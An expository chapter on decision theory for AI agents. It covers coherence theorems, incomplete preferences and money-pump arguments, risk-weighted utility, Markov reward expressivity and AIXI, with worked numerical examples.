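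The theorem assumes that every option already has a number in every state, so the agent can already compare any two results. It also assumes expected utility for gambles with known odds, since the coin toss scores 0.5 only by averaging 2 and −1. Wald derives only the probabilities, and even these can be absurd. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen is undominated no matter how much evidence there is that spills happen in the hall.

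These assumptions are central to a dispute about "coherence theorems". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the term for results, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, that derive utility maximisation from axioms about preferences. Others have used it for a stronger claim, that any agent which fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that nobody has proved such a theorem. Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. "Dutch book" theorems show that people whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that are sure to lose, but these theorems constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominance but assumes complete, transitive preferences.

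Defenders reply that all theorems have premises and that informal summaries leave some of them out. They also point out that an agent with a price for every swap provably must avoid cycles to be safe from money pumps. But such an agent already has complete preferences, and completeness is the axiom that critics doubt most.

### Options that an agent cannot compare

Suppose a town uses an AI agent to plan its spending, and the agent ranks neither a new library nor a new park above the other. The agent may be indifferent between them, or it may have a gap in its preferences. If it were indifferent, it would prefer whichever option came with an extra $1,000 for the town, but with a gap it may still rank neither above the other.

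Completeness is usually defended on the grounds that people do choose in the end, but they may choose arbitrarily. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), theorists including Savage himself denied that rationality requires completeness. The difference between choosing an option and preferring it matters when AI systems are trained on human judgements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the standard practice of making people pick one of two answers without letting them say that they can't compare them. People who can't decide then look inconsistent.

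Thornley's case shows how a gap in an agent's preferences might lose it money. The options are the library (A), the park (B), and the same library with $1,000 less in the account (A-minus). The agent prefers A to A-minus but cannot compare either with B. It holds A, and someone offers it B in exchange. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. Someone then offers it A-minus for B, and it may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. If it makes both trades, it has lost $1,000 and gained nothing.

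The agent can escape by never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it turned down earlier. After giving up the library (A), it refuses A-minus and keeps the park. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the policy ruled out option Y and left the agent with X, which it liked even less. Y would have to be worse than the library it had turned down, so X would be worse than the library too. An agent that knew only worse options lay ahead would have kept the library.

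Gustafsson accepts that nothing forces the agent to lose money in Thornley's case, so he constructs a longer series of offers. The agent starts with the library, and the offers stop once it accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The library, less $1,000 |
| 2 | The library, less $2,000 |
| 3 | The park |
| 4 | The park, less $1,000 |

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps the library at no cost. At the fourth offer it might accept or refuse, because it can't compare the library with the park less $1,000. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with the park less $1,000 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the park, so a cautious agent would accept the park. At the second offer the agent is in effect choosing between the park and the library less $2,000, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks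 a loss of $2,000 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the library less $1,000, so it pays $1,000 immediately.

Thornley's policy also blocks this. An agent that has refused the park will not later accept the park minus $1,000, so it can safely refuse all the offers. Gustafsson objects that the policy breaks separability. The park is gone by the fourth offer, and he sees nothing irrational in ignoring it. His objection has some force if the question is what rationality demands, but much less if it is how an AI system will behave. An engineer can give the system a memory of what it has refused, and the system never has to override a preference to use that memory.

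*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley and reports that Sami Petersen has formalized the policy as a rule that makes such agents invulnerable to money pumps. On this view, rationality requires only that someone could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without contradiction.

In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell give another argument that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Suppose the planning agent scores each change on two scales, one for reading and one for open space, and accepts a change only if neither score falls. Tomorrow it will get one of two offers, with equal probability. One raises reading by 10 and lowers open space by 1, and the other does the reverse. The agent would refuse either offer and gain nothing. If it committed today to accepting whichever offer came, its expected gain would be 4.5 on each scale. By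 its own standards, it therefore prefers to commit, and it then acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two scores.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen denies that gaps in an agent's preferences lead to dominated strategies. His agent compares whole plans at the start, so it would already choose the plan of accepting either offer. Wentworth answers, in the discussion of that work, that such an agent acts as if its preferences were complete once it picks a plan. Petersen replies that a single choice is too little evidence of an agent's preferences. An agent choosing between a library, a better library and a park might take the park today and the better library in an identical situation tomorrow, so it can't strictly prefer the park. It also can't be indifferent between the park and each library, since it prefers one library to the other.

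Wentworth's description fits a single run of the agent. As the agent turns down more options, its policy rules out more, and an observer could eventually fit a utility function to its later choices. But the agent's original preferences allowed several such functions, so nobody could have predicted from them which one it would follow.

Gaps in an agent's preferences cause other difficulties when outcomes are uncertain. An agent might have no preference between a library and a park for a town, even when $1,000 is added to either one. One option gives the town a library if a coin lands heads and a park if it lands tails. Another gives a park plus $1,000 on heads and a library plus $1,000 on tails. The second option has the same chance of each building and always adds $1,000, but however the coin lands, the agent doesn't prefer its result to that of the first. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete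 Preferences* defends choosing the second option because it offers better chances overall.

Incomplete preferences are commonly represented with several utility functions, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another only if every function gives it a higher expected utility. Suppose one function gives the library 10 and the park 0, another reverses these numbers, and both give a swimming pool 4. A coin toss between the library and the park then scores 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers it to the pool, but it prefers neither the library nor the park to the pool. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a reason to doubt the independence axiom. It proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with the principle that if one lottery is preferred to another, at least one of its outcomes must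 be preferred to an outcome of the other.

### The Allais choices

Some critics accept completeness but object to independence. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, one between lotteries 1 and 2 below and one between lotteries 3 and 4. Many people choose 1 over 2 because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose 4 over 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

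| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last two columns use utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, but no other utilities would make expected utility fit both choices. Preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m) + 0.01·u($0). Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives

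0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).

Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires the reverse. The two pairs differ only in that an 89% chance of $1 million in the first becomes an 89% chance of nothing in the second, and under the independence axiom this change should not affect the choice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends these preferences with a theory of risk-weighted expected utility. An agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes in order from worst to best, the formula is

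u(x₁) + r(p₂ + p₃)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. The table uses r(p) = p², which suits a cautious agent because it shrinks the weight of any improvement that isn't certain. Lottery 2 then scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than lottery 1, and lottery 4 still beats lottery 3. Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities, just as they differ in what they want.

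Her theory never recommends a lottery over another that gives better chances of better prizes, so none of its individual comparisons looks foolish. But a series of choices can lose money for someone with the Allais preferences. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether a woman with these preferences holds lottery 2 or lottery 3. After the toss, a dealer will offer to exchange lottery 2 for lottery 1, or lottery 3 for lottery 4, for a $200 fee. She would accept either exchange. Before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she plans to make whichever exchange is offered, her chances are exactly the same, but she will be $200 poorer. Because she foresees this, she will pay the dealer $100 now to make no offers, even though she could keep her original gamble for free by refusing every exchange. Gustafsson uses a money pump of this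 form against the Allais preferences.

Defenders of such preferences can advise her to plan to refuse and stick to that plan. Gustafsson's answer is stronger here than against Thornley's policy. The planning agent had no preference between the park and the cheaper library, so its policy only settled a choice its preferences left open. The woman with lottery 2 prefers lottery 1 even after paying $200, so sticking to her plan means choosing what she likes less. An engineer could still build an agent that uses Buchak's formula to pick a whole policy at the start and then carries it out. No dealer could pump this agent in this way, but its choices after the toss would depend on possibilities the toss had already ruled out.

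### Infinite and unbounded stakes

Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, might refuse any risk of death for the extra bar. This violates the continuity axiom. It treats death as infinitely worse than losing a candy bar, which no ordinary utility function can represent.

Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for this axiom. An agent that violates it will pay the same amount, say a penny, to remove a 10% risk of the worst outcome, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. The penny does reduce the risk, so the agent does not suffer a sure loss, though the payment looks wasteful. Bales gives the example of an AI system that treats suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and pay for any reduction in its probability. A swindler who promised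 such a reduction would not necessarily get the money, since the system would check whether spending it another way did more good.

In practice, an agent that treats its worst outcome as infinitely bad would almost always ignore its lesser goals. Almost anything it does could slightly change the probability of that outcome, so the lesser goals would affect its choice only between actions that make the outcome equally likely.

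Utilities can also cause trouble when they are all finite but have no upper limit. A St Petersburg game with fast-growing prizes, like Menger's, has infinite expected utility. After playing once, an agent that maximises expected utility holds a finite prize, and however large that prize is, the agent would pay a dollar to exchange it for a new game. The new game is no better than the first, so the agent has in effect paid a dollar for the game it already had. Gustafsson avoids such cases by restricting his argument to lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

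The upper limit on utility that Arrow recommended prevents this, but it also makes additional lives count for very little once many have been saved. If saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000), saving a million lives scores 0.9990 and saving two million scores 0.9995. The agent would then choose to save one million people for certain over a 99.9% chance of saving two million and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody. An agent that counted every life equally would accept that gamble, but it would also give up a certain million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving slightly more than a billion.

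### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Levine gives the usual reason to expect agents to be utility maximisers. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may over time favour agents that an observer can model as maximising something. Bales identifies three claims in this kind of argument and rejects them all: that there is a money pump for every axiom, that advanced AI will avoid money pumps, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help anyone predict its behaviour. The first claim fails because there is no money pump for the continuity axiom, although Bales allows that modellers could drop continuity or adopt it as a convenient simplification.

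Bales begins his case against the claim about avoidance with institutions under heavy competitive pressure. Company boards often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though each member's are transitive. Companies survive with such boards, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles or because voting has other benefits. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people make finer distinctions and so have more ways to be inconsistent.

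He then weighs the benefits of consistent preferences against the effort of achieving them. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. A would-be exploiter can usually lie or threaten instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. The effort of removing every inconsistency could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail.

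A system that designs its own successor has a further reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor will then spend resources to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's preferences.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. He still expects some pressure towards maximizing expected utility, strongest in situations that a system often faces and where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right given his evidence. Company boards show that cyclic preferences can survive competition, but a board whose members regularly lost money to a dealer would probably change its procedures.

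Bales points out that any behaviour fits some utility function. An agent might pay a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It still counts as a maximiser if it most wants a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Predicting what a system will do therefore requires independent evidence about what it values, and that evidence may be more useful than expected utility theory.

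The arguments support expected utility for an agent that can compare every pair of options, considers only the options still open, and will accept a small enough risk of any loss for the sake of a gain. If such an agent departs from expected utility, there is some possible situation in which it will pay for something it could have had for free. A designer who gives every outcome a finite number has already made the outcomes comparable, and if she also wants the machine to treat risk this way, expected utility is the right score for its choices. Someone who wants to use expected utility to predict a system built in another way has to show that the system meets these conditions and will often face situations in which violating them leads to losses.

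## How is a goal written into an artificial agent?

The cleaning robot had four possible outcomes, so its designer could put a number on each. A machine that acts for a long time has far too many outcomes for that. Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of 4 actions at each step and then receives one of 10 percepts. Each step can go in 40 ways, so a run of 1,000 steps can go in 40¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number with 1,603 digits. The designer therefore needs a rule that calculates a score for any possible run.

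One option is a utility function, which gives a single number u(h) to a whole history h, the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time. It can score anything the history records, such as the number of parcels delivered or the longest time a customer waited. The other option is a reward function, which gives a number to each step, and the history's score is the sum of these numbers. Reward functions are standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward.

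### Markov decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of starting in each state, a probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

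The score for a whole run is the discounted sum of its rewards, called the return:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its size, and one fifty steps away for about 0.5%. Discounting keeps the return finite even if the robot never stops. If no reward is above 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

The value of a state under a policy π is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π. It satisfies the equation

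V(s) = R(s, a) + γ·[P(s₁|s, a)·V(s₁) + P(s₂|s, a)·V(s₂) + …]

where a is the action that π picks in s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that might follow. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. An optimal policy picks, in every state, the action that makes this total as high as possible.

Suppose the delivery robot can take the main road, which earns 1 per step, or a short cut, which earns 2 but has a probability of 0.2 of leaving the robot permanently stuck and earning nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the main road gives V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. Always taking the short cut gives V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V is about 7.1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are 2 and about 3.3, so the short cut is better. The two policies have equal value when the discount factor is 5/6. Engineers often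 choose a discount factor because it makes learning easier, but it is part of the goal and can change which behaviour is best.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences make this true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among lotteries over finite histories. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, the lottery over histories it produces is always preferred.

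If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function over histories exists, and it is easy to turn it into rewards. After each step t, the designer pays the agent the change in utility that the step has caused:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history h followed by t. The drawback is that this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the latest step, and researchers then call it a Markov reward.

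Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences fit a Markov reward exactly when they satisfy a fifth axiom as well, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A stand for the step t followed by the lottery A. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all lotteries A and B

[1/(1 + γ(t))]·(t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]·B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))]·(t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]·A

When γ(t) is 1, each side is a fair coin toss. On the left, heads brings t and then A, while tails brings B. On the right, heads brings t and then B, while tails brings A. The designer has to be indifferent between the two tosses, so she does not care whether the step delays A or B, even if she much prefers one of them. For other values of γ(t), the axiom means that putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t).

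Under the five axioms there is a utility function, with a utility of 0 for the empty history, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To derive the equation from the axiom, let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. Taking the expected utility of both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·A) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). A constant γ(t) of 0.9 gives ordinary discounting, and a constant of 1 gives a plain sum. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after step t counts, as at the end of a game.

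*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives a similar equation from an axiom that is easier to picture. The axiom, called memorylessness, requires that past events never affect which of two futures is better. The designer then needs only two numbers for each possible step, a reward and a multiplier. The delivery robot needs 80 numbers instead of one for every history.

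### A goal that needs a memory

Some simple goals fail this test. Suppose the designer wants the robot to make exactly one delivery, so a history with one delivery scores 1 and any other history scores 0. Let d be a step in which the robot delivers a parcel. One delivery scores 1, so r(d) = 1. Two deliveries must score 0, but the equation gives

u(d·d) = r(d) + γ(d)u(d) = 1 + γ(d)

which is 0 only if γ(d) is −1, outside the permitted range. Allowing negative multipliers would not help, because three deliveries must also score 0 and the equation gives

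u(d·d·d) = r(d) + γ(d)u(d·d) = 1 + γ(d) × 0 = 1

whatever γ(d) is. The goal breaks the memorylessness axiom, since a delivery is better than no delivery at the start and worse than no delivery once the robot has made one.

The designer can repair this by adding a count of past deliveries to the percept. The first and second deliveries are then different steps, so they can have different rewards. She sets the reward at +1 for the first delivery, −1 for the second and 0 for any more, so the total is 1 after one delivery and 0 after two or more. She must not discount these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that made its second delivery fifty steps after its first would lose only about 0.005, and would score nearly as well as one that stopped after the first.

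Bowling and colleagues suggest a general version of this repair. The designer adds a small automaton that tracks the relevant part of the past, and the fifth axiom only has to hold for steps that include the automaton's state. Each repair makes the state larger, so the agent has more to learn. An automaton that recorded the entire history would make any utility function fit, but the agent would never meet the same state twice.

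### Rankings that no Markov reward produces

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that such failures are not rare. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each of these three kinds of task, they proved that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward can express.

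One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose Bob is a robot that alternates between an east depot and a west depot, picking up either a parcel or a letter at each visit. Alice accepts two policies, "parcels in the east, letters in the west" and the reverse. She rejects "always parcels" and "always letters". A policy's value is the sum of what it earns at each depot. Together, the two acceptable policies earn the rewards for parcels and letters at both depots, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two totals are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than the unacceptable ones.

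If the percept also records what Bob picked up last time, Alice can reward him for picking up something different. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that reward machines, automata that change the reward according to what has happened, can produce a ranking of this form, while Markov rewards cannot.

In another, less problematic example, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs from it only in a state Bob never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but they lead to exactly the same histories, and Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start.

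Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets as the acceptable policies became less alike. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. This is too strong, since in an environment with a single state Alice can give a higher reward to the actions she accepts.

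Alice can find out whether her task has a suitable reward. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. The requirement that acceptable policies have higher values than the others is therefore a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can quickly solve or show to have no solution. The answer applies only to the environment she tested. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

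These results concern sets and rankings of policies. If Alice wants just one policy, and it always picks the same action in the same state, she can set the reward to 1 for that action and 0 for any other. But she then has to know the right behaviour in advance. Skalse and Abate compare whole rankings because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

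### Several objectives

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, and many people doubt that one number can cover all three. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to one based on a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, for example, a single reward cannot rank policies by their worst result on any objective or by how many targets they meet. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that having several goals is not in itself a problem, because the weights can even change with circumstances if the state records them. They think the difficulty comes from goals with limits, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death below some level.

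Suppose a firm wants its delivery robot to earn as much as possible while keeping the daily risk of collision to at most 10%. The fast route earns 10 with a 15% risk, and the slow route earns 6 with a 5% risk. The firm prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot goes out.

| Plan | Expected earnings | Probability of collision | Within the limit? |
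|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 15% | No |
| Slow route | 6 | 5% | Yes |
| Half the time fast, otherwise stay in | 5 | 7.5% | Yes |
| Half the time slow, otherwise stay in | 3 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Half the time fast, otherwise slow | 8 | 10% | Yes |

With the coin toss, both routes are within the limit and the firm prefers the fast one. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A bigger memory doesn't help, because the four axioms are required whatever the reward depends on. The firm could instead subtract 40 from the robot's score for each collision, which gives the fast and slow routes an expected score of 4 each. But the last plan in the table, which is the best one under the limit, then also scores 4, and no penalty can make it score higher than both of the routes it mixes.

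A designer might also want safety to come first, so that no gain in earnings makes up for any increase in the risk of an accident. This preference violates the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that if preferences satisfy the other axioms, including memorylessness, an equation like Bowling's still holds, but each reward is a list of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and uses later ones only to break ties. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer path, and picks the more rewarding of two equally safe paths. As described earlier, ties in risk are rare, so such an agent's lesser goals hardly ever count. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

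### Risk and lost options

Some attitudes to risk are easier to accommodate. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second earns 5.5 on average. No Markov reward can express a general aversion to risk in the total, but a utility function over histories can. If utility is the square root of the total, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. The designer can turn this into rewards by adding the running total to the percept and making each reward the increase in the total's square root. The first 5 then give a reward of 2.24 and the next 5 a reward of 0.93.

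Other attitudes to risk are harder to express. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance, which measures how much the total varies. The robot first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the best policy requires remembering the first reward. Bowling and colleagues say that adding this memory to the state solves the problem. With the memory added, a reward can make this policy the best one, but no reward can reproduce the designer's whole ranking. Under expected utility, a mixture can never rank below both of its parts, but she scores a certain total of 0 at 0, a certain total of 2 at 2, and a fair coin toss between them at −2.

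Rewards also fail to capture goals about what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate use the example of an instruction that a robot should always be able to return to where it started. Two robots can go through the same states and actions though only one has a way back, so a reward based on what they do is the same for both.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a Markov reward commits the goal to all five axioms, so anyone who writes one should ask whether the axioms suit the goal. The fifth axiom is the least worrying, because a designer who notices that the past matters can usually add the relevant history to the state. If the goal violates one of the other four, she has to change either the goal or the scoring method.

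### The designer's observations and the agent's

The preferences in Bowling's theorem may belong to the agent or to its designer. If they belong to the agent, it can compute the reward from its own percepts. A designer's preferences are among histories of what she observes, which may include things the agent never sees. For example, a delivery robot might observe only that it left a parcel at a door, while the designer hears from the customer whether it arrived. Bowling and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms. She calculates the rewards from her own observations, applies any discount, and sends the robot the resulting numbers.

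In this second case, the theorem guarantees that the signal ranks policies as the designer does, but not that a robot trained on the signal will come to share her preferences. The robot learns only from the rewards and its own percepts. If every parcel it left at a door during training also reached the customer, "leave it at the door" and "get it to the customer" would have earned the same rewards.

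### AIXI

In a Markov decision process, the designer usually knows what the states are, even if the agent has to learn how they follow one another. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no such description. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each environment ν a starting weight of

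w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It updates the weights as percepts arrive and follows the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, averaged over all the environments.

Suppose only two programs still fit everything AIXI has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left earns a reward of 1 if the first program is correct, going right earns 3 if the second is correct, and the wrong choice earns nothing. The expected rewards are 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If a later percept contradicts the first program, the second gets a probability of 1 and AIXI goes right.

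*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation. AIXI serves as an imperfect theoretical ideal with which to compare real agents. The shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its weights are badly chosen. Deliberate exploration can reduce this problem.

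The original AIXI maximises rewards that arrive as part of its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, so the percepts need not include any reward. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require the function to be continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. (This is a separate condition from the continuity axiom.)

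For example, an agent might earn 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing for later presses. It gets 0.5 if it first presses at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so there is no best policy. The goal "Make exactly one delivery, ever" is not continuous either, because a second delivery could come after any number of steps and reduce the score from 1 to 0. But "Make exactly one delivery in the first 1,000 steps" is continuous.

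### Histories that beliefs leave unfinished

Some of the programs AIXI considers produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give a probability of 0.5 to finding a door open and 0.3 to finding it closed, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Calculating the expected utility of whole histories requires a rule for handling the missing 0.2, which is easy to overlook when utility is a sum of rewards.

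The usual answer is to treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and its history stops. The designer then has to assign a utility to histories that end early as well as to those that go on forever, and the agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing 0.2 as ignorance instead. The history continues, but the agent's beliefs don't specify how, so the 0.2 could belong to any continuation. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the agent scores each policy by its lowest expected utility under any of them. In effect, it assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation. Mathematicians call this score a Choquet integral.

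If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two approaches agree for sums of rewards, because the worst continuation is to receive nothing forever. They can disagree when the lowest reward is not 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the history has a probability of one half of stopping before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The table compares always taking the safe action with always taking the risky one, first with these rewards and then with 3 subtracted from each.

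| Rewards | Missing probability treated as | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| −2 and −1 | Death | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance, assuming the worst | −2 | −5/3 | Risky |

If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the risky policy earns 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. If it is interpreted as ignorance, the agent expects at least the lowest reward, 1, at every step, plus another 1 for as long as its beliefs predict the higher reward, which gives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

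Subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the choice of an agent that treats the gap as death. When all rewards are negative, such an agent gets a higher score by ending the history sooner. Adding the same constant to the utility of every history changes no choices, but subtracting 3 at every step lowers the utility of long histories more than that of short ones. An agent that treats the gap as ignorance assumes that every history goes on forever, so the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount and does not change its choice.

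Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. A third option is to ignore programs that make no prediction and rescale the rest, which would turn 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375. The worst-case method has the technical advantage that, for a suitable utility function, a computer can produce rising estimates that approach a policy's value. This is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. A designer who chooses the death reading has to decide how good or bad it is for a history to end. If she writes the goal as a sum of rewards, she has already decided this, because an ended history earns 0 at every later step.

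## When does it make sense to say that an AI system has a utility function?

A designer who writes a reward function knows what score she has built her agent to maximise. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to produce text from a vast number of examples. Some researchers say that these models have utility functions, even though nobody writes one into them. That claim can be trivially true or quite informative, depending on which functions count as utility functions.

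### Every policy maximises something

Take any policy π that picks one action, π(h), after each history h, and define a reward as follows:

R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Saying that a system maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour, because any policy π maximises a reward that gives 1 for each step on which the agent follows π and less for any other step. This construction works equally well for a chess program and for a broken vacuum cleaner that spins on the spot. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

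The trivial function also predicts nothing, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy. Suppose a warehouse robot always takes the shortest route to a parcel, and the robot and parcel can each be on any of 100 squares. The trivial function needs an entry for each of the 10,000 combinations of positions. A one-line function that gives 1 for reaching the parcel and subtracts 0.001 for each step accounts for the same behaviour. It also predicts which way the robot will go after someone puts up a new wall, a situation for which the trivial function has no entry.

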